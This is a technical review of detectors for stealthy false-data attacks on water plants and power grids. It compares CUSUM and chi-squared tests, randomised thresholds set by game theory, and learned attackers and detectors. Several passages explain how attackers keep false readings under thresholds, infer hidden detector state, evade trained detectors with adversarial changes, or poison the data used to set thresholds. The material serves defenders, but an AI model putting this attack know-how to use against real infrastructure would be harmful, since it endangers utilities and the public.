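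Urbina and colleagues evaluate detectors by attack impact instead of detection rate. They plot the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against T, the average time between false alarms. A lower curve means a better detector. To get T for each threshold, they run the detector on data without attacks and divide the length of the run by the number of alarms. They then look for the most damaging attack that stays below the same threshold. They prefer T to the false-alarm rate because some tests do not reach a decision at every check, and because a low rate can mislead when attacks are rare.

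The new measure requires someone to decide which deviation counts as harm. The experiments also used greedy attacks, which maximise the deviation at each check separately. An attacker who plans the whole attack might cause a larger deviation, so the measured impact is a lower bound on the worst case. Detection rates remain useful for broken sensors and for attackers who don't know the detector.

*Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* (Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou, 2019) presents a detector for attacks that leave no residual and reports precision and sensitivity above 99 per cent. These figures measure how well the detector finds the attacks it was built for, not how much harm an attacker could still cause after studying it.

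### Experiments with water, acid and grid frequency

Urbina and colleagues first measured the trade-off on a tank in the treatment plant. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attack succeeds if the reported level is 0.3 metres below the true level when the inlet closes. The detector forecast the level every second from the flows in and out. They measured T by running the plant for eight hours without an attack, and the impact by running 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average.

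Attacks could spill a large amount of water without triggering the single-moment test unless its threshold was very low, and thresholds that low caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented the overflow at a threshold with a T of 170 minutes, or about 10,000 checks.

The 170-minute figure is rough, since eight hours at that rate contain only about three false alarms, and a count of three is compatible with a true T from about one hour to thirteen. The result also covers only one filling of the tank. Errors in a tank do not fade, so an attacker with more time could carry them over from one filling to the next.

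In the pH experiment, how fast an undetected attacker could do damage depended on the quality of the forecast. No simple formula describes how the water responds to acid, so Urbina and colleagues fitted a linear model of order 20 and two nonlinear models of order 50 and 100 to recorded data (the order measures a model's complexity). They ran ten undetected attacks of about four minutes each against a CUSUM with each model. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filters, pipes and probes. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 with the order-100 model, but less than three minutes with either of the others.

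A better model leaves smaller residuals when nothing is wrong, so the operator can set a lower threshold for the same time between false alarms, T. No model in this experiment kept the pH above 5 indefinitely. T was also at most about two minutes, and no operator would tolerate false alarms that often.

Urbina and colleagues could not attack a working utility, but its data gives more realistic false alarms than a test plant's. They recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large US water facility with over 100 controllers, forecast each signal from its own past, and calculated the impact of ten-minute attacks. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the single-moment test for the same T. Including a second, closely correlated signal in the forecast reduced the impact further, assuming the attacker controls only one of the two.

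Their last test simulated a power grid that has to stay close to 60 hertz. The attacker controlled the equipment that adjusts generation but not the sensors. This attack is harder to hide, because changes in demand also move the frequency and the attacker cannot choose the readings directly. The simulated attacker knew future demand exactly, which no real attacker would. Forecasts that used the control commands limited the impact about ten times better than forecasts from past frequencies alone. CUSUM did better than the single-moment test except when false alarms came every few seconds.

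In the simulation, the damage an undetected attacker could do also depended on the type of control. With proportional control, which responds only to the present deviation, the attacker could use false commands to hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. After Urbina and colleagues added integral control, which responds to the accumulated deviation, the frequency returned to 60 hertz, and the attacker had to reduce the false command to zero to stay undetected. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. False sensor readings had the same lasting effect under both kinds of control.

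### Can the attacker know the running total?

The chi-squared test uses only the present residual, so an attacker needs to know only the forecast and η. CUSUM also keeps a running total, S, which the control centre does not send over the network. Murguia and Ruths regard this as an inherent advantage of CUSUM. They argue that an attacker who wants to raise S to h without triggering an alarm must know the exact value of S just before the attack, and would need every observation since the detector started to reconstruct it.

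Keeping S secret does not reduce the long-run error an attacker can cause. An attacker who keeps J at or below b from the first check never raises S, so there is no alarm whatever S was at the start. This attacker loses only the initial push that knowing S would allow, and in a stable process its effect would have faded anyway. Working out S does not require the full history of J either, because each time S returns to zero, its later values depend only on later values of J.

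Umsonst and Sandberg showed in 2019 that an attacker can estimate the internal state of other detectors if they are linear. Their proof does not apply directly to CUSUM, which is nonlinear because its statistic cannot fall below zero, but keeping the state off the network gives little protection for either kind of detector.

It is more useful to keep the filter's forecast secret, because an attacker who does not know it cannot choose the residual. *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks* (2020) shows that an attacker who knows the full model and reads all the sensors can perfectly work out the controller's internal state, which contains the forecast, unless the controller's own dynamics are unstable. Few operators would choose an unstable controller for the sake of secrecy, so the paper proposes adding random noise to the controller's calculations.

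Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, tried the complete attack on a laboratory rig with two heaters and two temperature sensors. Before launching the worst-case attack, the attacker has to estimate the controller's state and then the detector's internal state, if it has one. With a stable controller the attack worked, and its impact came close to the theoretical worst case. Integral action slowed the estimation of the controller's state, and an attacker who went ahead with an imperfect estimate set off the alarm. Noise in the controller also exposed the attack. Both defences rely on a quantity that keeps changing, so the attacker has to keep estimating it, whereas a fixed secret such as η has to be learned only once.

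The rig was also used to compare the chi-squared test with a detector that keeps a moving average of the residuals, giving the newest one a weight of 0.2. Both had a T of 20 checks. The attack had less impact with the moving average because that detector tolerates a smaller steady residual. The chi-squared test, with η = 5.99, tolerates 2.45 standard deviations. The moving-average test multiplies the squared length of its average by 9 and compares the result with 4.39, so it tolerates only 0.70. For a CUSUM on J with two sensors, the tolerated residual cannot go below √2, or 1.41. The moving average keeps the signs of the residuals, so ordinary noise largely cancels while a steady bias does not.

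### What a longer time between false alarms costs

*Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) studies the shape of the curve that Urbina and colleagues proposed. It considers only stable processes, since the impact is otherwise unlimited. For the chi-squared test, the impact of a zero-alarm attack is √η times a constant that depends on the process and the length of the attack. With two sensors, η equals 2 ln T, so the impact grows in proportion to √(ln T).

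This curve is concave, so each further increase in T adds less impact than the one before. Anand and colleagues derive an exact condition for concavity when the number of sensors is even, and the condition held in every case they checked, up to about 20 sensors. The curve's shape determines whether an operator gains by switching randomly between thresholds, which the next section discusses.

They also show a single-sensor case in which the curve bends the other way at very small T, and conclude that a fixed threshold is better there. According to their appendix, however, the plot shows the square of the impact, which is proportional to η. For one sensor, η bends upwards when T is below about 1.7 but √η does not, so the exception disappears if the operator cares about the size of the deviation and not its square. A control room would never use such a small T anyway, because the alarm would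 sound at more than half of all checks.

For CUSUM, Anand and colleagues used a version that adds up each sensor's residual with its sign. In an example with one sensor and an attack lasting ten checks, the impact rose linearly with h. The long-run limit of Murguia and Ruths does not depend on h because the push that h allows fades over time, but ten checks are too few for it to fade. Under a standard approximation, h grows roughly with the logarithm of T. If b is half a standard deviation, each tenfold increase in T adds about 2.3 standard deviations to h.

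With the chi-squared test and two sensors, raising T from 100 to 10,000 removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and increases the impact by 41 per cent. To halve the impact at T = 10,000, the operator would have to lower T to 10, which means a false alarm every ten minutes at one check a minute.

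## Choosing the threshold as a game, and randomising it

An operator cannot have both rare false alarms and a small attack impact, so someone has to decide how to trade one against the other. This trade-off can be calculated once both are expressed as costs. False alarms cost c/T, where c is the cost of one false alarm multiplied by the number of checks in the period considered. (This c is a single number, unrelated to the list of shifts in the attack Hc.) The cost of a zero-alarm attack is its impact, I(T), which rises with T. The operator can read I(T) from the kind of curve that Urbina and colleagues measured.

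### One fixed threshold

Umsonst and Sandberg (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Choosing a Detector Tuning*, treat the choice as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The operator first fixes a threshold, then the attacker learns it and responds with a stealthy attack adjusted to it. Expecting this response, the operator picks the T with the lowest total of false-alarm cost and impact. Umsonst and Sandberg prove that a best choice exists under practical assumptions and give two conditions under which it is unique.

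Suppose the impact is 5√(2 ln T), its form under the chi-squared test with two sensors, and c = 1,000. The total cost is lowest, at 19.5, when T is about 726. It rises to 21.2 if T is ten times larger and to 28.4 if T is ten times smaller. An operator who is unsure of the costs should therefore err towards a higher threshold.

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models a game in which the operator also moves first, but the attacker does not try to evade detection. The attacker chooses only when to start, and the attack continues until the detector raises an alarm. In this game, a higher threshold does harm by delaying detection.

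Their example is a water network over 24 hours, with damage proportional to the hourly demand. If each false alarm adds 8 to the operator's loss, the best fixed threshold has a detection delay of six hours. The worst attack starts in hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and the operator's total loss is 181.86. Ghafouri and colleagues then let the threshold vary with the time of day, with each change adding 10 to the loss. The best schedule tolerates a delay of 23 hours until late morning, one hour around the peak and three hours afterwards. The total loss falls to 138.88. The worst attack now does only 39 units of damage, which more than offsets the rise in the other losses, from 83 for false alarms alone to about 100 for false alarms and threshold changes together. If each change adds 45 or more, a fixed threshold is best.

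*Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Umsonst, 2019) points out that this game does not fit stealthy attacks, because an attacker who stays below the threshold never triggers the alarm that is supposed to end the damage. *A framework for joint attack detection and control* (Niu and Clark, 2019) also varies the threshold over time against an attacker who responds to it, but leaves out the cost of false alarms.

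### Drawing between two thresholds

In all of these games the attacker knows the current threshold. *Optimal Stealthy Attack under KL Divergence and Countermeasure with Randomized Threshold* (Kung, Dey and Shi, 2017) proposes drawing the threshold at random, so that an attack of any strength has some chance of being detected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) works out the probabilities the operator should use to draw it.

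In their game, the operator randomly draws a value of T from a list at the start of each period and keeps the matching threshold until the period ends. The attacker knows the process, the filter's forecast, the list and the probability of each value, but not which value was drawn. The attacker gains the attack's impact if it raises no alarm and nothing otherwise, and the operator loses whatever the attacker gains.

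Take c = 1,000, which could mean 1,000 checks in a period and a cost of 1 per false alarm. The operator can choose T = 100, where false alarms cost 10 and the largest undetected attack has an impact of 10, or T = 1,000, where false alarms cost 1 and the impact is 20. The attacker only needs to consider two attacks, each as large as one of the thresholds allows. The operator's costs are:

| Threshold drawn | Small attack (impact 10) | Large attack (impact 20) |
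|---|---|---|
| T = 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| T = 1,000 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

If the operator always uses T = 100, the attacker chooses the small attack and the cost is 20. If the operator always uses T = 1,000, the attacker chooses the large one and the cost is 21.

Now suppose the operator draws T = 1,000 with probability u and the strict threshold otherwise. The small attack passes under either threshold and always earns 10. The large attack passes only under T = 1,000, so it earns 20u on average. As long as u is at most one half, the attacker cannot earn more than 10, the same as under the strict threshold alone, so raising u reduces false alarms without increasing harm. Above one half, each extra percentage point reduces the loss from false alarms by 0.09 but adds 0.20 in harm. The best choice is therefore u = ½, which gives an average loss of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 from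 false alarms and 10 from the attack, or 15.5 in total.

At these odds the attacker earns 10 from either attack. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the attacker must also mix the two attacks so that the operator has no reason to change the odds. If the attacker uses the large attack with probability v, moving from T = 100 to T = 1,000 cuts the operator's false-alarm cost by 9 and adds 20v in harm. The two amounts are equal at v = 0.45. The operator's cost is then 10 + 0.55 × 10 = 15.5 with T = 100, and 1 + 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 20 = 15.5 with T = 1,000. The operator catches half of the large attacks, or 22.5 per cent of all attacks.

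### When mixing is worthwhile, and with what odds

Number the operator's options T₁ to Tₘ, from the strictest threshold to the loosest (m here counts thresholds, not meters). Umsonst and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with a random threshold exists if and only if

c/Tₘ₋₁ ≤ c/Tₘ + Iₘ,

where Iₘ is the impact at the loosest threshold, averaged over what the operator believes about possible attackers. If the condition fails, the loosest threshold is cheaper than any other even when the attacker exploits it fully, so the operator should always use it. In the example, the condition is 10 ≤ 21.

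The average includes the possibility that there is no attacker. If an attack takes place in a fraction π of periods, the condition in the example becomes 10 ≤ 1 + 20π, or π ≥ 0.45. An operator who expects attacks less often should keep T = 1,000 all the time. If only one period in 100 contains an attack, randomising is worthwhile only if the large attack does at least 900 units of harm, as much as 900 false alarms. An attack that overloads a transmission line might well do that much.

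For an attacker with one known goal, the odds have a closed form. Let Tᵢ be the strictest threshold in use. The operator chooses the odds so that the probability of drawing Tⱼ or a looser threshold is Iᵢ/Iⱼ for every j from i to m. An attack sized for Tⱼ then earns Iⱼ × Iᵢ/Iⱼ = Iᵢ on average, whatever its size. The probability of each option is the difference between neighbouring ratios:

- Tᵢ has probability 1 − Iᵢ/Iᵢ₊₁
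- Tⱼ, between the two ends, has probability Iᵢ/Iⱼ − Iᵢ/Iⱼ₊₁
- Tₘ has probability Iᵢ/Iₘ.

For each j above i, the attacker uses the attack sized for Tⱼ with probability (c/Tⱼ₋₁ − c/Tⱼ)/Iⱼ, and uses the attack sized for Tᵢ the rest of the time. The strictest threshold in use, Tᵢ, is the lowest one for which these probabilities add up to no more than 1. Suppose the operator in the example adds a third option, T = 10, with an impact of 5. Using it would require the attacker to choose the attack of size 10 with probability (100 − 10)/10 = 9, which is impossible, so the operator never draws T = 10.

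The same rule applies in the triangle when the attacker controls only the meter on line 2-3. The attack's impact is 2.3 megawatts at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and 3 megawatts at 1 per cent. If the operator's costs justify using both thresholds, the operator uses the looser one, with the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 1.96/2.58, or 76 per cent, of the time. Compared with always using the tighter threshold, this keeps the attacker's average gain at 2.3 megawatts and cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 2 per cent.

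### Several possible attackers

The operator usually doesn't know what an attacker wants, so Umsonst and colleagues allow several types, each with its own impacts and its own probability. A table of every combination of attacks would be enormous. With six thresholds and five types it would have 6 rows and 7,776 columns. They show that a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly, gives the same answer. Its half for the operator amounts to finding odds u₁ to uₘ that minimise

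Σ uᵢ c/Tᵢ + Σ π_φ G_φ,

where π_φ is the probability of type φ and G_φ is that type's best average gain. The constraints are that the odds are non-negative and add up to 1, and that G_φ is at least Iⱼ(φ) × (uⱼ + … + uₘ) for every type and every j. With six thresholds and five types, that makes 30 constraints on the gains.

### The four-tank experiment

Umsonst and colleagues applied the method to a linear model of four water tanks with two sensors, running a chi-squared test twice a second. An attack lasted 1,000 checks, a little over eight minutes. The operator could set T to 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000, and c was 43,200, the number of checks in six hours. The researchers chose these values for illustration.

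One of the five attacker types did nothing, representing no attack. Each of the others tried to shift the water level in one of the tanks and earned the square of the shift at the end of the attack. The table gives the operator's odds for three sets of beliefs.

| Operator's belief | T = 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack 60%, each tank 10% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
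| Each tank 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Two tanks 49% each, the others 1% each | 0 | 33% | 17% | 10% | 7% | 33% |

The closed form explains these numbers even though there are several types. The attacker's gain is proportional to η, which for two sensors is 2 ln T, so the six impacts are in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5:6. The chance of drawing the loosest threshold is therefore 3/6 if the strictest one in use is the third, and 2/6 if it is the second. All four active types have the same ratios, so the operator's beliefs affect only which threshold is the strictest in use. In the last row, the operator expects attacks on the two tanks where they do the most harm, and adds T = 100.

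With the odds in the first two rows, an attacker gains on average as much as under a fixed T of 1,000, or half as much as under T = 1,000,000. The operator gets one false alarm in about 3,750 checks instead of one in 1,000. At two checks a second, that is still a false alarm about every half hour.

The last row gives the operator's equilibrium probabilities against a single attacker who aims for the largest shift in any tank. In 96 per cent of cases, this attacker chooses an attack sized for T = 100 or T = 1,000, although the operator uses the loosest threshold a third of the time. The published probabilities imply impacts of about 534 at T = 100, 801 at T = 1,000 and 1,067 at T = 10,000. With these impacts, the best fixed threshold, T = 1,000, would give the operator a total loss of about 844, compared with 685 for the random threshold, a reduction of 19 per cent.

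These equilibria were calculated, without any attacks carried out on the tanks. In the journal version, Umsonst and colleagues call studying more complex processes an important next step. They add that the game needs only the worst-case impact at each threshold, so an operator could also use it for attacks on pumps or valves.

### What the attacker may find out

The equilibrium assumes that both sides choose at the same time, but an attacker who learns the operator's odds first gains nothing. Umsonst and colleagues warn that watching the switching pattern first might help the attacker. However, the attacker cannot affect the false-alarm cost, so the game has the same solution as a zero-sum game, in which it makes no difference who commits to a mixed strategy first. In the example, an attacker who knows that the odds are half and half still earns 10. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in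 Infrastructure Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector-placement game, where the order of play does not change the payoffs if the players' interests are directly opposed. The argument fails if the attacker wants something other than harm to the operator, such as a profit on the electricity market.

Knowing the draw matters much more, because the attacker would then always use the largest attack that passes, earning 10 in half of the periods and 20 in the other half. That averages 15 per period and would raise the operator's cost to 5.5 + 15 = 20.5, compared with 20 for a fixed threshold of T = 100.

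Umsonst and colleagues argue that the randomly drawn threshold stays secret because the detector sits outside the control loop, so the threshold does not affect the sensor data. The response to an alarm may still reveal it, for example if the operator stops using a reading. An attacker who can see such responses could test the threshold with one slightly larger false value. At T = 100, staff expect about ten false alarms in 1,000 checks, so one more would hardly stand out. Drawing new thresholds more often makes what the attacker learns go out of date sooner.

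Anand and colleagues study random switching against an attacker who always knows the threshold in force. They find that switching beats a fixed threshold with the same average T wherever the impact is a concave function of T. Suppose an operator with two sensors switches evenly between T = 100 and T = 10,000. The impact, in units of the process constant, averages 3.66, compared with 4.13 for a fixed T of 5,050. But switching produces more false alarms, about one in 198 checks, because half the checks have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A fixed T of 198 gives the same false-alarm rate and has an impact of only 3.25. For two sensors, a fixed threshold has a lower impact than switching at the same false-alarm rate whenever both values of T are above about 1.65. Randomising is useful only while the attacker is uncertain which threshold is in force.

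### Alarms that come too late

Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that assuming an attacker gains nothing from a detected attack favours the defender. They justify the assumption on the grounds that operators of critical infrastructure have to react quickly and that an exposed attacker loses their investment.

Suppose instead that the large attack in the example does a quarter of its harm before staff stop it. The attacker then gains 20 from it under the loose threshold and 5 under the strict one. To limit that gain to 10 on average, the operator can use the loose threshold only a third of the time, and the total cost rises from 15.5 to 17. If the attack does half its harm before staff react, the attacker never gains less than 10 from it, and a fixed T = 100 is best again. Randomising therefore suits processes where harm builds up slowly and staff act on alarms. Most alarms at a strict threshold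 are false, but a steady large attack would set off the alarm at every check, so staff could easily tell it from ordinary noise.

The game also requires the attack to end before the next draw. Umsonst and colleagues reason that operators will not switch often because reconfiguring a large system is costly. A longer attack would help the operator. If the large attack must survive two independent draws to do harm, its payoff is 20u², and the operator can use the loose threshold 71 per cent of the time without giving the attacker more than 10.

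### Prices that nobody knows exactly

The operator needs values for c, the impacts and the probabilities of the attacker types. Umsonst and colleagues suggest taking them from a risk assessment, and compare their method to ARMOR, game-theoretic security software used at Los Angeles airport.

An error in c affects only which thresholds are in use. In the example, half-and-half odds beat both fixed thresholds for any c up to about 2,200. The odds depend more on how the operator measures harm. The four-tank calculation measured harm as the square of the shift in water level. If harm is instead proportional to the shift, and T = 1,000 is still the strictest threshold in use, the chance of drawing the loosest threshold rises from 50 to 71 per cent.

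### Where the threshold hardly matters

The benefit of randomising depends on how much the impact changes with the threshold. Under CUSUM, h does not affect the long-run error in a stable process, so a long attack has almost the same impact at every h. The ratios are then close to 1, and the closed form assigns nearly all the probability to the largest h. An operator facing such attacks gains little from randomising h and can instead choose a long time between false alarms.

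The impact of false data that leaves the residual unchanged does not depend on the threshold. If both impacts in the example are 20, the total loss is 30 with the strict threshold fixed and 21 with the loose one fixed. Using the strict threshold even some of the time adds false alarms without stopping an attack. The operator can randomise the line reactances instead of the threshold.

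## Learned attackers and learned detectors in the grid

The threshold rules described so far assume that the operator knows how J is distributed when nothing is wrong, has a correct model of the grid, draws independent samples, and sets the threshold on data that no attacker has tampered with. Machine learning weakens all four assumptions, sometimes through the attacker's use of it and sometimes through the operator's.

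| Premise | Learned attacker | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Known null distribution | Can imitate it closely | Has no formula for it and estimates it from past scores |
| Known grid model | Fits a substitute for H to past readings, so keeping H secret protects less | Often replaces H with a fitted model, which may fail in new conditions |
| Independent samples | Can choose each false reading in the light of earlier ones | Often scores overlapping stretches of readings |
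| Untouched data | Can falsify readings that later become training data | Treats whatever recurs in its training data as normal |

### Attackers who learn the manifold

In the AC model, the measurement manifold is curved because power flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angle differences. As in the DC model, J depends on how far the readings are from the manifold but not on where along it they lie.

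Untampered readings cluster around the manifold, so a long record of them reveals its shape. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If it can use only as many numbers as the grid has states, it can reconstruct the readings well only by learning how they depend on one another. Xiao and Weng study how this affects detection in AC grids when an attacker has such a record but no model of the grid.

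An attacker who generates false readings with an ordinary autoencoder is often detected, because the network can produce physically impossible readings. Suppose a reading always equals the square of some state, so it can never be negative. A network that encodes the reading as its cube root and decodes it by cubing reproduces every genuine reading perfectly, but if the attacker shifts the code slightly below zero, the network outputs a negative reading. Xiao and Weng avoid this by building the general form of the power-flow equations, which is the same for every grid, into the network. When they left the equations out on the 57-bus system, the false readings had much larger residuals and the chi-squared test detected more of them.

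The simulations covered IEEE systems of 14, 30, 39, 57, 118 and 200 buses, each with 1,440 time steps, demand profiles from a Pittsburgh utility and 2 per cent measurement noise. The false readings went through a chi-squared test and a trained detector that raises an alarm when an autoencoder reconstructs readings poorly. For false-alarm rates α from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the share of false readings that passed exceeded 1 − α for both detectors in every system. More passed the trained detector, which had to learn from data the relations that the chi-squared test takes from the true grid model.

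Larger attacks were a little easier to detect. At α = 5 per cent, the pass rates were:

| Size of the attack, relative to the standard one | Passed the chi-squared test | Passed the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

The smallest attack barely changes the readings, so its alarm rate should be close to the honest one. At 3.0 per cent for the chi-squared test, it suggests that the honest rate in these simulations was below the intended 5 per cent. The largest attack raised the rate to 7.6 per cent, which is too small a change to notice from single alarms. A CUSUM that counts alarms could detect it eventually. If alarms go from a rate α to a rate d, the divergence per check is

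D = d ln(d/α) + (1 − d) ln[(1 − d)/(1 − α)].

With T = 10,000 and independent checks, the formula (ln T)/D gives a delay of about 360 checks if the honest rate is 3 per cent and about 1,500 if it is 5 per cent. At one check a minute, these delays are about six hours and about a day.

Xiao and Weng also offer a proof that the false readings pass at least a fraction 1 − α of the time, whatever the size of the attack, if the network rebuilds every honest reading exactly, noise included. That condition is unrealistic because the meters make m independent errors, and a network that compresses the readings into n numbers has to lose some of those errors. The proof also has a gap. It shows that the false readings belong to the set of readings that normal operation can produce, but concludes from this that they pass as often as normal ones do. With Gaussian noise, that set contains every possible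 list of readings, including those that set off the alarm. The AC version of the Hc result still holds, so an attacker who has found the true manifold can move the readings along it unnoticed. Xiao and Weng attribute the falling pass rates to limited data and an imperfect fit, so their experiments are better evidence than their proof.

The experiments also show how an operator can make learning harder. Cutting the record from 1,440 time steps to 144 lowered the pass rate. The pass rate also fell when the attacker could falsify fewer readings on the 14-bus system, and it dropped sharply below a certain number. Because utilities increasingly send their readings to outside analytics platforms, the archive of past readings is worth protecting as well as the meters.

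### An attacker with some of the meters

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested a learned attack under tighter limits. Only 87 buses in their 300-bus system had meters, and the attacker could read and falsify the meters at 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of those buses. The attacker knew neither the grid model nor the detectors, whereas the ten trained detectors had learned from labelled examples of eight kinds of attack, including this one.

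On average, the attack evaded the trained detectors in 84 per cent of checks and the chi-squared test in 83 per cent. It distorted the estimated demand at individual buses by a combined 4.1 gigawatts, about 22 per cent of all demand. The errors nearly cancelled, so the estimated total was off by only about 30 megawatts, and an operator who compared totals would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Even so, the chi-squared test raised an alarm at about 17 per cent of checks, over three times the intended rate. By the same calculation as before, a CUSUM on these alarms would need about 100 checks to detect the attack. That is about four days with the simulation's hourly readings, or under two hours at one check a minute. Alarms in neighbouring hours are unlikely to be independent, which could lengthen the delay.

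Another learned attack in the same comparison replaced the readings with invented ones that did not depend on the current state of the grid. When the attacker controlled every meter, 96 per cent of these attacks passed the chi-squared test. When the attacker controlled fewer meters, none passed, because the genuine readings were inconsistent with the invented ones. The trained detectors caught most of these attacks even when the attacker controlled every meter.

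### Thresholds for trained detectors

A trained detector gives each set of readings a score, such as the error an autoencoder makes in reconstructing them. No formula gives the distribution of this score, so the operator runs the detector on attack-free readings held out from training and sets the threshold at a quantile of their scores, as Umsonst and colleagues do. Islam and colleagues set their thresholds this way, and the false-alarm rate on new data averaged 5.4 per cent.

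The quantile limits only false alarms, and only on honest readings that resemble the sample. A detector that ignores the readings, draws its score uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm above 0.95 has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but it also catches only 5 per cent of attacks. The detection rate depends on how attacks score, which cannot be estimated from the honest sample.

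Unlike any residual test, a detector trained on the raw readings learns which states are usual, so it may react when false data moves the estimate to an unlikely place on the manifold. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* trained three kinds of classifier on classical attacks, which leave the residual unchanged, and reported F1 scores of at least 0.96 on new attacks of that kind. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect.

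The same classifiers were then tested on three attacks generated by neural networks, on the 14-bus and 118-bus systems. The neural-network classifier scored 0.00 in all six cases, a support vector machine scored 0.00 in four, and a set of decision trees scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The classifiers had been trained on attacks that shifted one or two states by 5 per cent, and little of what they learned carried over to the generated attacks.

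Adding physics-based inputs to a learned detector helps against crude attacks. In experiments by Islam and colleagues, false data that scaled readings at random evaded a detector based on the grid's connections in 90 per cent of checks, but in only 5 per cent when the detector also received the mismatches between the readings and the AC equations. The learned attack still evaded the strongest detector of this type in 74 per cent of checks.

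### Small changes that hide an attack

An attacker who knows a trained detector can add small, calculated changes to the false data so that the detector classes it as normal. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They work because many tiny changes can add up in the detector's score.

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 readings, with weights of equal size, and meter noise gives the score a standard deviation of 1. Shifting every reading by a tenth of its noise standard deviation, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. The same shifts raise the average of J by at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. In a grid with 500 degrees of freedom, noise alone gives J a standard deviation of about 32, so the chi-squared test's alarm rate would rise only slightly.

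Attackers without access to the detector can train a substitute and adjust the false data to evade it. In tests by Islam and colleagues, such an attack passed 90 per cent of checks by the plain connection-based network but only 12 per cent of checks by the version with physics inputs. Changes that fool one trained detector may therefore fail against another that uses different information.

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, replace the single network with a pool of networks that classify the readings together. The pool makes the boundary between normal and attacked readings random. In simulations on IEEE systems, it detected adversarial false data with up to 94.2 per cent accuracy. Combining it with deliberate changes to the lines' reactances raised the accuracy above 99 per cent and made the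 networks much easier to keep up to date. As with a random threshold, the defence is weaker once the attacker knows the draw, and an attacker with a similar pool could look for changes that fool most of the networks at once. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026) proposes a lighter defence that pads the detector's input with extra values.

### False readings in the training data

An attacker who can falsify readings while the operator collects the honest sample can raise the threshold. If α is 5 per cent, the operator sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of all scores lie above it. If 4 per cent of the scores are false and very high, they make up four of those five percentage points, so only about 1 per cent of honest readings exceed the threshold. In the triangle, this raises η from 3.84 to about 6.6. Once 5 per cent of the sample is false, the attacker can push the threshold as high as the false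 scores go.

Operators who want few false alarms are the most exposed, because a threshold set at a low α takes fewer false samples to corrupt. At α = 0.1 per cent and one check a minute, about ten minutes of false readings in a week are enough to corrupt it. This weakens the earlier advice to make α very small when attacks are rare, at least where the threshold comes from data. For J, the operator can compare the threshold with the chi-squared table and investigate a large gap, but there is no such table for a trained score.

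The fitted model is also vulnerable to false readings in its training data. If certain false readings recur there, the model learns the relation among them as part of normal operation and gives low scores to later attacks of the same shape. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work on graph autoencoders that address such poisoned data, but they trained the detectors in their own comparison on correctly labeled simulated readings.

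Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, would add another difficulty. At each check, the detector would either wait or raise an alarm, and it would be penalized for every false alarm and every check of delay. The ratio of these penalties would take the place of η, much as the cost c does in the threshold games. The operator would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on separate attack-free data, and the detection delay would hold only for attacks like those in the training simulator.

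### Checking the loops

Several 2026 detectors look for the errors that learned attackers make. Li and colleagues' detector uses the loop conditions that the triangle illustrates. The operator supplies a list of the grid's loops but no line reactances. For each loop, the detector finds the weighted sum of the line flows that varied least in past readings, which should be close to the true loop condition. It calculates these sums for new readings and combines them into one score.

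Working loop by loop needs less data than learning all the conditions at once. Li and colleagues derive the average squared score of an honest reading under the learned weights. For one loop it is approximately

σ² (1 + (lines − 1)/(past readings − lines)).

If the detector learns each condition from the whole grid, the number of buses replaces the number of lines in the formula. With 200 past readings from the 118-bus system, learning from the whole grid inflates the noise by about 143 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a loop of three lines. Shorter loops inflate the noise less, so the detector uses the set of independent loops with the smallest total length.

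Li and colleagues tested four learned attacks on DC models with noise of 0.02 units, about 2 megawatts. The table gives the range of F1 scores, in per cent, across the four attacks. The forecasting network raises an alarm when readings deviate from their expected pattern over time.

| System | Chi-squared test | Forecasting network | Loop detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 28–38 | 34–56 | 44–50 |
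| 30-bus | 20–50 | 58–60 | 92–96 |
| 57-bus | 16–19 | 44–56 | 99 |
| 118-bus | 66–75 | 52–56 | 99.5–100 |

The detector did badly on the 14-bus system, which has only 7 independent loops, and nearly perfectly on the 118-bus system, which has 69. On AC models it did slightly worse but could still identify the period of the attack.

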